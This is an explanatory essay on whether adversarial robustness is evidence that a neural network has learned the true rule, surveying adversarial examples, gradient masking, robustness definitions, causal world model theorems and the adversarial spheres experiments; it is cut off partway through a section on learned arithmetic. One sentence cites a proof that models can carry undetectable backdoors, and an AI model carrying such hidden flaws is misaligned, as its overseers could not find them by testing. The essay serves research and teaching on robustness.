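# Is adversarial robustness evidence that a neural network has learned the true rule?

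## What an adversarial example is, and what "the true rule" means

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights until the function's outputs match the answers in a set of examples, such as photographs labeled with the objects in them. If the network then answers correctly on new photographs, it may have learned the true rule, the function that gives the correct answer for every input. Or it may have learned a surface approximation, which agrees with the true rule on typical inputs but differs from it elsewhere, so further tests on typical inputs do little to tell the two apart.

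Adversarial robustness is a network's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone searches for changes to the input that make it fail. Many researchers treat it as a sign that the network has learned the true rule, because the search goes beyond typical inputs. The strength of this evidence depends on how good the search is and on what "learning the true rule" means.

### A panda and a gibbon

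Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a classifier mislabel it. They found the change by maximising the network's error, and the same change could make a second network err, even though it was trained on different data. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. The two pictures look the same to a person, but the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence (*Adversarial Examples*, 2018).

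The pattern looks like noise, but it comes from a calculation. For each pixel value, the gradient of the training cost gives the direction, up or down, in which the network's error grows. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε in that direction:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its label, θ the network's weights, J the cost and η the resulting change. For the panda, ε was .007, the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. Goodfellow and colleagues say such small steps have a large effect because they add up. Suppose part of the network takes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. If every input changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum increases by εmn. The total change therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Random noise of the same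 strength mostly cancels out.

They concluded that classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label".

An adversarial example is an input that someone has found by searching for one the network answers wrongly. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, argues that the standard for "wrongly" is correct behaviour, not human perception, since people make mistakes and fall for optical illusions too. The oracle is whatever supplies the correct answer. For arithmetic it is a formula, for chess it is the rules of the game, and for photographs the best available oracle is usually a panel of people.

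### The perturbation set and robust accuracy

Researchers give each altered picture the same label as the original, because asking the oracle about each one would be slow and expensive. Goodfellow gives this reuse of labels as the real reason for limiting the changes. Ideally, the changes would be as large as possible without changing the correct answer. He writes that it is a common misconception that they should be imperceptible. The set of changes that the search may make is called the perturbation set.

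Researchers usually define this set by limiting a norm, a measure of the size of a change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and a common limit for small colour photographs is 8/255 of the brightness range. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L0 norm is the number of pixels that change.

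The choice of norm affects which changes a robustness test allows. Goodfellow compared the norms on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. Random noise of up to .3 per pixel left a 4 recognisable and had an L2 length of 4.8. But MNIST also contains a 4 and a 9 that are only 2.83 apart in L2, so an L2 limit wide enough to admit the noise also admits changes that turn one digit into another. When the digit changes this way, the test penalises a network that computes the true rule and rewards one that wrongly keeps its original answer. An input that causes the second network's error is called an invariance-based adversarial example. Under L∞, the noise is the smaller change, as it should be, at .3 compared with .76 for the closest pair of different digits.

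With the set in place, robust accuracy is the share of test inputs on which no allowed change makes the network depart from the original label. The usual way to raise it is adversarial training, that is, training on inputs altered to make the network fail. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem over the perturbation set S, with L as the loss and E as the average over the data:

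min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation searches for the change δ that most increases the current network's loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. For the inner part they used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small gradient-sign step and projects the result back into S if it has left.

### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

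A successful attack proves that a network fails on an input, but when an attack finds nothing, a better one still might. Robust accuracy measured by attack can therefore overstate the true figure but never understate it. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and it labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. When attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8/255, the same network scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty.

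Later figures at the same limit are better, but still well below 100%. Ten networks from a public ranking score between 43.21% and 70.69% in *Auto-ART* (2026). The networks in *VanillaBench* (2026) score between 27% and 64%, compared with 82–94% on unaltered images. These figures are also upper bounds.

Testing a network with attacks can greatly overstate its robustness. Most attacks follow the network's gradient, so a defence that spoils the gradient can make them fail without removing the adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Some contained steps with no usable derivative, some randomised the input, and others ran such long chains of computation that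 the gradient vanished or exploded.

Athalye and colleagues found a way around each obstacle. When a defence first cleaned the image with a non-differentiable filter, they ran the filter normally on the forward pass but computed the gradient as if it left the image unchanged. This approximation was good enough for the attack because the filter's output is close to its input. The attacks reduced the accuracy of six of the seven defences to 9% or less and partly broke the other. Adversarial training in the style of Mądry and colleagues held up, with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

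The same paper lists warning signs of masking, including a one-step attack that does better than a many-step attack, and accuracy that stays above zero even when the attacker can change the input without limit. These signs help, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence that shows none of them may still be masking its gradients.

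A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that the network's answer stays the same throughout the perturbation set of a given input, so it doesn't depend on a search for adversarial examples. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, prove a simple version for a network that chooses between two classes by the sign of a score. Suppose the score cannot change by more than C per unit of distance. If the score at some input has the correct sign and a size of at least s, no change to the input smaller than s/C can flip the sign. With s = 3 and C = 2, every input less than 1.5 away gets the same answer.

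Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy, and attacks give an upper bound. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that certificates generally hold only for a specific set of inputs. They also prove only that the network's answer stays constant around an input; whether that answer is correct at every nearby point depends on the oracle.

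### Three things that "it learned the true rule" can mean

Even if a network really is robust, the claim that it has learned the true rule can mean several things. The weakest meaning is that the network gives right answers on typical inputs, which ordinary test accuracy already measures. A much stronger one is that it gives right answers on every input in the task's domain, including kinds absent from the training data. The claim can also mean that the network reaches right answers by a particular algorithm, such as adding numbers column by column and carrying.

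Robustness bears most directly on the claim about every input. It cannot settle the claim about the algorithm, because robust accuracy depends only on the output a network gives for each input. Two networks that compute the same function by different methods therefore have the same robust accuracy.

People easily assume that a system that gives the right answers uses the right method. Jacobsen, Geirhos and Michaelis call this the "same strategy assumption" in The Gradient's *Shortcuts* (2020), an essay on shortcut learning. A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on the usual test and fails when conditions change. In their simplest example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. During training, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network classifies new pictures of that kind correctly.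 When the shapes switch corners, it still classifies them by position and gets them wrong. Position and shape were equally good solutions on the training data, and the result is surprising only because people are biased towards shape.

The essay also describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and its predictions relied largely on each hospital's rate of pneumonia.

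The classic comparison is with Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s who seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or stood out of sight. The horse was responding to small, involuntary movements that questioners made when the tapping reached the right number. Harder sums would not have exposed this, since a questioner who knew the answer would still have given the cue, so Pfungst had to vary the cue itself. Likewise, a robustness test exposes a network's shortcut only if the perturbation set contains changes to whatever the shortcut uses.

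### Right or wrong, robust or brittle

Correctness and robustness can therefore combine in four ways. A program that adds correctly on every input is right and robust, as long as no allowed change to the input alters the correct sum. The panda classifier is wrong and brittle because it departs from the true rule on images close to ordinary photographs. The other two combinations, right but brittle and wrong but robust, make it harder to infer correctness from robustness.

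A network can classify all its data correctly and still be brittle. Petersen and Zech construct such a case. In a two-dimensional version, the true rule is the sign of the first coordinate, and every data point has a second coordinate of zero. Suppose a classifier computes a score of 0.1 times the first coordinate plus 0.9 times the second, and answers with the sign of that score. It is right on every data point. But its score is 0.1 at (1, 0) and −0.008 at (1, −0.12), so its answer flips, although the true rule gives the same answer at both points. The large weight on the second coordinate caused no errors on the data because that coordinate was always zero. If the data had covered every meaningful input, a classifier that was right on all of it would have had no adversarial examples. Datasets of photographs don't come close to covering every meaningful input, and a real classifier may be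 brittle for other reasons too. It may use non-robust features (patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse), or its features may interfere with one another because a layer represents more of them than it has dimensions (superposition).

A network can also be wrong and robust. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against a strong attack, the networks ended up giving the same answer to every image, so no change to an image could alter it. Low robust accuracy reveals this failure, because that answer matches few of the labels. But a network that sorted stars from moons purely by position could score highly on both ordinary and robust accuracy without using shape at all, because slight changes in brightness do not move a star across the picture.

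Since all four combinations occur, robustness is not proof of the true rule. It can still be evidence, and the weight of the evidence depends on a comparison of likelihoods. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem:

odds after the test = odds before × P(survives | true rule) / P(survives | surface approximation)

If no perturbation in the set changes the correct answer, a network that computes the true rule on every input passes the robustness test with probability 1. The strength of a pass as evidence for the true rule then depends only on how often a surface approximation would also pass.

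Passing a test can be weak or strong evidence, depending on how the test looks for failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the faulty system passes about 99.9% of the time, while a perfect one always passes. A pass is only about 1.001 times as likely from the perfect system, which makes it almost no evidence. Now suppose, for illustration, that a deliberate search would find the fault nine times out of ten. The faulty system would then pass only 10% of the time, so a pass would be 10 times as likely from the perfect system. Someone who began by giving the true rule a 20% chance should then raise that to about 71%.

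Gradient masking pushes the ratio back towards 1, because the search would fail even if errors existed. A perturbation set that does not alter a shortcut's cue has the same effect. Adversarial training probably has a similar effect, since it selects networks for passing this kind of test and so makes a surface approximation much more likely to pass. Failure is far less ambiguous, because one genuine adversarial example shows that the network does not compute the true rule on every input. By that standard, every CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of 70% fails on three test images in ten. For such networks, the remaining question is whether higher robust accuracy means a closer approximation to the true rule.

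## The argument from robustness to the true rule, and what can be proved about it

A robust accuracy of 100% is the easiest case to reason about, even though the CIFAR-10 networks fall well short of it. The argument that a network with such a score has learned the true rule rests on four premises:

1. A surface approximation differs from the true rule on at least one input.
2. If some allowed change makes the network depart from a test input's label, the search finds it.
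3. No allowed change to a test input alters its correct answer.
4. The search found nothing.

These premises prove that the network agrees with the true rule on every input the search can reach from a test input, but the argument needs it to agree everywhere. Suppose the search can reach an input z from a test input x. The search would have found any failure at z, and it found none, so the network gives z the same label as x. No allowed change alters the correct answer, so that label is also correct for z. To conclude that the network agrees with the true rule everywhere, one must add that any surface approximation it might have learned goes wrong on some input the search can reach.

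That is a strong assumption for images. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values with 256 possible levels each, and a limit of 8/255 lets each value take at most 17 of those levels. The sets around all 10,000 test images together contain fewer than one in 10³⁶⁰⁰ of the possible pictures. This figure exaggerates the gap, because nearly all the other pictures are noise that no panel of people would label. But those other pictures also include almost every photograph of a cat. Even agreement with the true rule on every input would not show which algorithm the network uses.

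For a network with a robust accuracy of 70%, the same reasoning applies to the 70% of test images that it classifies correctly under every allowed change. So higher robust accuracy means the network agrees with the true rule around more test images, as long as the search for changes that fool it is strong and the allowed changes don't alter the correct answer.

Both conditions can fail. Gradient masking can hide adversarial examples from a search, and certificates cover only particular inputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that a network can contain flaws that no efficient test of its answers will reveal. Whether the condition on correct answers holds depends on the researcher's choice of perturbation set. That choice is always a compromise, because building a distance measure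 that matched the oracle exactly would be as hard as solving the task. How much this matters depends on the definition of "robust".

### Constant near the input, or correct near the input

Two definitions of robustness are in common use. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, state both for strings of bits, where the distance between two strings is the number of bits that differ. Let c be the true rule, h the function that the network computes, and B(x) the "ball" of all strings within ρ flips of x. For an input x drawn at random from the data:

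constant-in-the-ball risk = P( some z in B(x) has h(z) ≠ c(x) )

exact-in-the-ball risk = P( some z in B(x) has h(z) ≠ c(z) )

Constant-in-the-ball risk compares the network's answer at the perturbed input z with the correct answer at the original input, while exact-in-the-ball risk compares it with the correct answer at z itself. Robust accuracy is one minus the constant-in-the-ball risk. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) describes the constant version as the most widely used. The exact version requires an oracle that can give the correct answer at every z.

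The two risks are equal when no change within the ball alters the correct answer. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, call this condition "truth proximity" and point out that it does not hold in general. They also discuss a third definition, which compares h(z) with h(x) and so does not use the true rule. It matches the exact version only if the network is also right on the original inputs.

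Without truth proximity, the true rule can fail the constant-in-the-ball test. Gourdeau and colleagues give the example of parity, the rule that outputs whether a chosen group of bits contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any bit in the group changes the correct answer, so a network that computes parity perfectly has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1, the worst possible, even though its exact-in-the-ball risk is 0.

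A classifier of continuous inputs can be required to keep its answer constant around every point, not only around the data. Izza and Marques-Silva (2025), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove that no classifier with more than one answer can meet this requirement, however small the allowed change. Their example is a classifier of single numbers that switches class at about 0.695, so any step across that point, however short, changes the answer. Every rule that gives more than one answer, including the true rule, has such a boundary.

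### An illustration with eleven bits

An invented task shows how much the two definitions can differ. The inputs are strings of 11 bits, and the true rule is to output the first bit. The data contain only two strings, all zeros and all ones, which appear equally often. A network that learns the majority rule, answering 1 when at least six bits are 1, is right on all the data. The table shows the results when the search may flip up to five bits.

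| Rule | Accuracy on the data | Constant-in-the-ball risk | Exact-in-the-ball risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the 11 bits | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| First bit (the true rule) | 100% | 1 | 0 |

Five flips cannot turn a string of eleven zeros into one with a majority of ones, so the majority rule keeps its answer. The true rule correctly changes its answer after a single flip. By the usual measure, the majority rule therefore has a robust accuracy of 100% and the true rule has 0%. The exact-in-the-ball test reverses these scores, because flipping the first bit of either string makes the majority rule wrong.

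A stronger search would not help. Every 11-bit string has at most five ones or at most five zeros, so the two balls cover all 2,048 strings. The majority rule is wrong on 772 of them, but even a complete search finds no failure, because it checks each string against the label of the string it started from. Adversarial training would make things worse, because it gives each altered string the original string's label, and across the two balls these labels match the majority rule exactly.

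Some researchers count a change to an input as adversarial only if the network's answer changes while the correct answer stays the same. Under this definition, no change is adversarial for the true rule. The same holds for the majority rule, because its answer never changes within the ball, so the definition does not distinguish the two rules.

Diochnos and colleagues found a similar distortion with a standard learning algorithm, so the problem is not confined to contrived data. Their true rules are conjunctions, which answer yes only when every bit on a certain list is 1. The algorithm begins by requiring all the bits and drops a requirement whenever a positive example violates it. If positive examples are rare, many needless requirements survive. Suppose the true rule requires 10 bits, and the learned rule requires those 10 and another 90. On random strings the two disagree only about 0.1%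 of the time. By their formula, changing the learned rule's answer takes 50 flips on average, so the needless requirements make the rule look very robust without making it more correct. Their bound for the exact version, which they call the error-region definition, shows that 11 flips or fewer are enough to reach a string on which the learned rule is wrong.

### When robustness becomes exact learning

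Exact-in-the-ball robustness is much closer to what people mean by learning the true rule. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that if this kind of risk is low enough, h and c agree at every point whose ball contains some of the data. If they disagree at a point z, every data point within ρ flips of z fails the test, because the search can move it to z. The risk is then at least the probability that an input from the data falls within ρ of z. A risk below the smallest nonzero value of this probability therefore rules out disagreement at any of these points.

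If ρ equals the number of bits, every ball is the whole domain. If the network then disagrees with the true rule on even one input, every data point fails, so the risk is either 0 or 1. A risk of 0 means that the network computes the true rule on every input, so robustness implies correctness here.

With smaller balls, the required risk can be too low to measure. Suppose all 11-bit strings are equally likely and the search may flip one bit. Each ball holds 12 of the 2,048 strings, so a risk below about 0.6% rules out every disagreement. With 100 bits, the risk must be below about 8 × 10⁻²⁹, and no feasible number of tests could show a risk that low.

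Training data alone is often not enough to produce a network that passes this test. Gourdeau and colleagues consider data in which the first two bits are always equal, while a coin toss decides whether the true rule is the first bit or the second. Both rules fit any amount of data, but they disagree once either bit is flipped. Whatever function the learner returns, its exact-in-the-ball risks against the two rules add up to at least 1, so its expected risk over the coin toss is at least one half. More generally, Gourdeau and colleagues prove that without assumptions about the data distribution, no learner can reliably reach low exact-in-the-ball risk from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the length of the string. The only exceptions are trivial classes, which contain only one rule, or two rules that disagree on every input.

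A network that passes the exact test on a non-trivial task must therefore have had some help, such as a favourable data distribution, an architecture biased towards the right kind of rule, or access to the oracle during training. A learner that can query the oracle on strings it chooses can directly find the relevant bits in the examples above.

### The strongest theorem in favour

A much more general result, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), concerns changes to the process that produces the inputs rather than to the inputs themselves. Richens and Everitt model this process as a causal Bayesian network, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. An agent observes some of the variables, makes a decision and receives a utility. Classification is one example, with the predicted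 label as the decision and the negative loss as the utility.

A distribution shift is then an intervention on the variables. The theorem uses local interventions, which replace a variable's value v with f(v) regardless of the other variables. Fixing a variable at one value and moving an object in an image are both local interventions. The theorem also needs mixtures, in which one intervention happens with probability p and another with probability 1 − p.

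Richens and Everitt assume that the agent makes the best possible decision under every mixture of local interventions, including interventions on variables it cannot see. The agent knows which shift has occurred, which makes the theorem stronger, since any knowledge needed under known shifts is also needed under unknown ones. They also assume that the decision does not influence the environment variables that affect the utility, and that the best policy depends on how the environment behaves. For almost all tasks of this kind, the agent's decisions are then enough to identify the whole causal graph over the variables that influence the utility, along with their joint probabilities. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the utility but never its average.

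The proof works by finding the mixtures of shifts at which the best decision switches. Suppose that treating a patient is better than waiting under shift A and worse under shift B, and that a doctor who always decides optimally switches to treatment when the probability of A reaches 25%. At that point the expected gain and loss cancel, so the benefit of treatment under A must be three times its harm under B. Each switching point gives such an equation, and enough of these equations determine the probabilities in the causal model.

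If the agent falls short of the best expected utility by at most δ, its decisions still determine an approximate causal model. The model's errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and it may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt checked this by recovering the model from an agent's decisions in 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables. They also proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to make decisions with close to the best expected utility.

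The theorem supports the argument about adversarial examples less than the paper's title suggests. Richens and Everitt list adversarial robustness among the shifts that interventions can represent, but a small change to the pixels is an intervention on the image only. It doesn't change the object in the picture or anything that determined which object was there. The theorem requires good decisions under both large and small interventions on all of these. Moving the star, for instance, is a local intervention that reveals that the network sorted stars from moons by position. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set of shifts still requires some causal knowledge, but they do not prove how much.

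The theorem shows that the agent's decisions contain enough information to work out the causal model, but the agent need not store that model in any recognisable form or consult it when deciding.

The work that followed has moved further towards agents and away from classifiers. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, drop the shifts and look at agents that pursue sequences of goals in an environment they can fully observe. Let P be the probability that a given action leads from one state to another. If the agent handles sequences of up to n sub-goals, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, then its choices determine an estimate P̂ with

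|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, the error is at most about 0.14 with n = 51 and about 0.04 with n = 501. The guarantee is weak for rare events. At P = 0.001, n = 51 and δ = 0.5, the permitted error is nearly nine times P, so a competent agent may know almost nothing about such events. The same paper proves that for an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action, even perfect decisions put no useful limit on the transition probabilities. An image classifier is more like this agent than like one that pursues long sequences of goals, because it answers once and stops.

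Work from 2026 builds on both theorems. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) similarly treats an agent as a map from shifts to policies, and calls an agent "robustly capable" if its policy is optimal under every shift. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up in which, according to its title, the causal result holds "even under mediation", that is, when decisions affect the environment. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) address the related problems of certifying an agent's world model and deriving what an agent must represent from how well it performs. None of this work shows that resistance to small pixel changes implies the broad robustness that the original theorem requires.

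### Why accurate networks can stay brittle

If learning from enough data led to the true rule, accurate networks would become robust on their own. In some domains, geometry prevents this because typical inputs lie close to errors unless the error rate is extremely low. Computation is among the other obstacles.

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, construct a task that a simple linear classifier learns quickly, though not robustly. A robust classifier exists, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify it. But no efficient algorithm can find it if the algorithm uses the data only through approximate averages, such as the average value of a pixel among pictures of cats. This very broad class includes stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. On this task, the number of averages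 such an algorithm needs grows exponentially with the dimension of the input, even if the approximations are extremely precise.

Bubeck and colleagues make robust learning difficult by hiding the pattern that separates two classes. They start with a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions and choose a few directions at random. Along those directions they place two well-separated classes, many of whose statistical moments match those of the bell curve. Someone who knew the directions could separate the classes with a wide margin, but averages over the data give almost no clue to what the directions are. The result shows that a brittle network may be the best that practical training can produce, even when the data would suffice for a robust one. Because the task is artificial, it does not prove that photographs pose the same difficulty.

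Gourdeau and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a construction that also supports the inference from robustness to the true rule. They take any rule that is hard to learn, copy each bit of its input an odd number of times, say five, and append the correct answer as one last bit. A network can score perfectly by reading the last bit, but flipping that bit makes its answer wrong. The true rule takes a majority vote within each group of copies, ignores the last bit and applies the hard rule to the result. Two flips cannot change any of the votes, so truth proximity holds. A network that withstands two flips must give the right answer whatever the last bit is, so it has learned the hard rule, at least on typical inputs. Robustness is strong evidence here because the perturbations can change the cue that the shortcut uses.

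Training can also produce a brittle network when a robust one would fit the same data. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved this in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* for two-layer networks trained on data that form clusters with nearly unrelated centres. In this setting, gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, leads to networks that classify new data well but can be fooled by small changes to the input. High accuracy on new data therefore does not guarantee robustness, even in this simple setting.

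A network can also become more robust without learning anything new about the rule. In *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, Głuch and Urbanke (2019) randomly divide the input space into small cells and give every point in a cell the answer that the original classifier gives most often on unlabelled data from that cell. The new classifier's answer can change only at the border of a cell, so small changes to inputs well inside a cell have no effect.

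The method requires the classes to lie far apart compared with the size of the allowed change. In the better of the two general bounds, the required gap grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, so for CIFAR-10 it would be thousands of times the allowed change. The required gap is smaller if the data lie near a surface of few dimensions. But the method does not use the true rule, so if the original classifier recognises hospitals instead of pneumonia, the new one will usually rely on the same shortcut while being more robust.

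## Experiments on tasks whose correct answer is known exactly

The theorems establish what is possible, but not what trained networks usually do. Tasks with an exact oracle are good for studying this because researchers can check the network's answer even after altering the input.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) introduced a task with a very simple true rule. Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space, given as a list of 500 numbers. Half of the points lie on a sphere of radius 1, and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The network has to tell which sphere a point lies on, so the true rule is to measure the point's distance from the centre.

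Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network on 50 million random points. ReLU networks are a standard design whose hidden units output zero unless their weighted input is positive. The trained network classified 20 million new random points without error. The researchers also searched for errors with projected gradient descent, keeping each point on its own sphere so that its correct answer could not change.

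The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. So typical points had errors very close to them, even though 20 million random tests had found none. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the experiment in fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors, though this does not prove that there were none.

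It is hard to tell from the weights of a ReLU network what rule it has learned, so they also trained a simpler network whose hidden units square their inputs. After a suitable rotation of the coordinates, this quadratic network computes

score = α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1

and answers "outer sphere" when the score is positive. The z's are the rotated coordinates of the point, and the α's depend on the network's weights. If every α were 0.8, the score would be 0.8 times the squared distance from the centre, minus 1. That gives −0.2 everywhere on the inner sphere and about 0.35 everywhere on the outer one.

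The network classifies every point on both spheres correctly if and only if each coefficient lies between 1/R² and 1, where R is the outer radius, so the coefficients need not be equal. For R = 1.3, the range is about 0.59 to 1. If one coefficient is 1.2, a point on the inner sphere on that axis has a score of 0.2, so the network wrongly places it on the outer sphere. A coefficient of 0.4 causes the opposite error at a point on the outer sphere, where the score is 0.4 × 1.69 − 1, or about −0.32.

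With an unlimited supply of new training points, all 500 coefficients ended up in the right range, so the network had learned the exact rule. With a training set of 1 million points, 325 of the 500 were outside that range. Yet this network also made no errors on 20 million random points, and Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. Those figures are from the paper's main text, but the caption of its histogram gives 394 wrong coefficients and an error rate of 10⁻¹¹ for a network trained on the same number of points. Either way, most of the coefficients are wrong, and random testing has no realistic chance of revealing this.

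The network can be so accurate because wrong coefficients cancel out. A random point has roughly the same share of its squared length along each axis, so its score depends almost entirely on the average coefficient. Suppose half the coefficients are 0.4 and the other half are 1.2. All are out of range, but their average is 0.8, and by Gilmer and colleagues' formula the network is wrong on fewer than one random point in a trillion. The network misclassifies a point on the inner sphere only if more than three quarters of the point's squared length lies along the axes with a coefficient of 1.2, and a random point has only about half its squared length along those axes.

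A network too small to represent the exact rule can still appear to make no errors. In 2,000 dimensions, a quadratic network with half the hidden units it needed had estimated error rates of 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one. Training can also move a network away from the exact rule. When Gilmer and colleagues started a quadratic network with weights that made no errors, training reduced its average loss, but after 1,000 steps it had adversarial examples.

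### Robustness as a measure of how rare errors are

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a bound that holds for any classifier of the spheres, whatever its design. Suppose that it is wrong on a fraction μ of the inner sphere. Its errors are as far as possible from the other points if they form a single cap around one pole. But in many dimensions almost all of a sphere lies near the equator, and even a cap that contains a tiny fraction of the sphere comes close to it. The average distance d from a random point to the nearest error therefore satisfies, approximately,

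d ≤ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

Here n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability μ. For n = 500, the formula gives these values:

| Error rate on the inner sphere | Largest possible mean distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.28 |

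The bound also implies that if the mean distance to an error is more than 0.21, the error rate must be below about 1 in a million. On this task, robustness therefore measures how rare errors are, even when they are too rare for random tests to find. Gilmer and colleagues measured three network designs at various stages of training and found mean distances close to the largest that the bound allows. Such networks can become much more robust only by making fewer errors, and cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million just doubles the distance. As with robust accuracy, a weak search for errors can overstate the distance.

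A complete search of both spheres would settle whether the network had learned the true rule, but a limited search that finds no errors shows only that they are rare or far away. At the error rate of 10⁻²⁰ estimated for the network with 325 wrong coefficients, the bound allows a mean distance to the nearest error of up to 0.41, which is more than the gap between the spheres. The bound therefore allows a network to be extremely accurate and quite robust even when most of its coefficients are wrong.

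A classifier can also be robust on the spheres without measuring the distance from the centre. Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) proved this in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* for a method that links each new point to the stored training points less than about 1.49 away. In high dimensions, two random points are almost always about 1.41 apart if both are on the inner sphere, 1.64 apart if they are on different spheres, and 1.84 apart if both are on the outer sphere. A new inner point therefore has links to the inner training points, while a new outer point usually has none. The method classifies points by this pattern of links, which small changes to the new point rarely alter.

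For a modest training set, the share of points on which the method fails shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. However, the theorem covers only changes of up to an eighth of the gap between the spheres, or 0.0375. The ReLU network's errors were on average almost five times that far away, so the theorem doesn't show that the method is more robust than the network at larger distances.

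Some networks fail on the spheres by keeping their answer when it should change. Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, studied networks trained on 100-dimensional spheres of radius 1 and 1.11. These networks could classify new points well but get every training point wrong once it was moved straight outwards or inwards to the other sphere. The move is only 0.11 long but changes the correct answer, so the moved points are invariance-based adversarial examples.

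Bachmann and colleagues traced the failure to the output bias, a constant the network adds to its final score. In the idealised networks they analysed, moving a point directly away from the centre multiplies the rest of the score by a positive number, so only the output bias can make the sign change. If the bias is too small, the network keeps its old answer. Either a larger bias or more training data fixed the problem. They attribute the failure to data in which only the distance from the centre matters, and say the failure does not directly carry over to other datasets.

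The link between robustness and error rate need not hold for other datasets, because it depends on the shape of the data. A sphere extends equally far in every direction. The handwritten digits of MNIST vary mostly along about 100 of their 784 dimensions, so errors can be much further from typical images than they can on a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues showed this by marking off a region at the far end of the direction of greatest variation. The region contains 1% of the images, but the mean L2 distance from an image to the region is 6.59.

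Networks trained on MNIST also depart from the pattern seen on the spheres. An ordinary network misclassified 0.7% of unaltered images and had a mean distance to the nearest error of 1.3. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified twice as many (1.4%) but was nearly four times as robust by this measure, with an estimated mean distance of 5.0. That estimate is probably too high, but Gilmer and colleagues think it reasonable to believe the gain is at least partly real.

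### Learned arithmetic

The correct answer to any addition problem can be computed exactly, and people who understand addition can guess where a superficial approximation of it will fail. Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, applied this understanding to a network designed to learn algorithms. The Neural GPU repeats the same operations for more steps when the input is longer, so it can process numbers longer than those in its training data. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, it correctly added more than 99% of much longer random pairs, even though a single wrong digit in a 100-digit answer counted as a failure.

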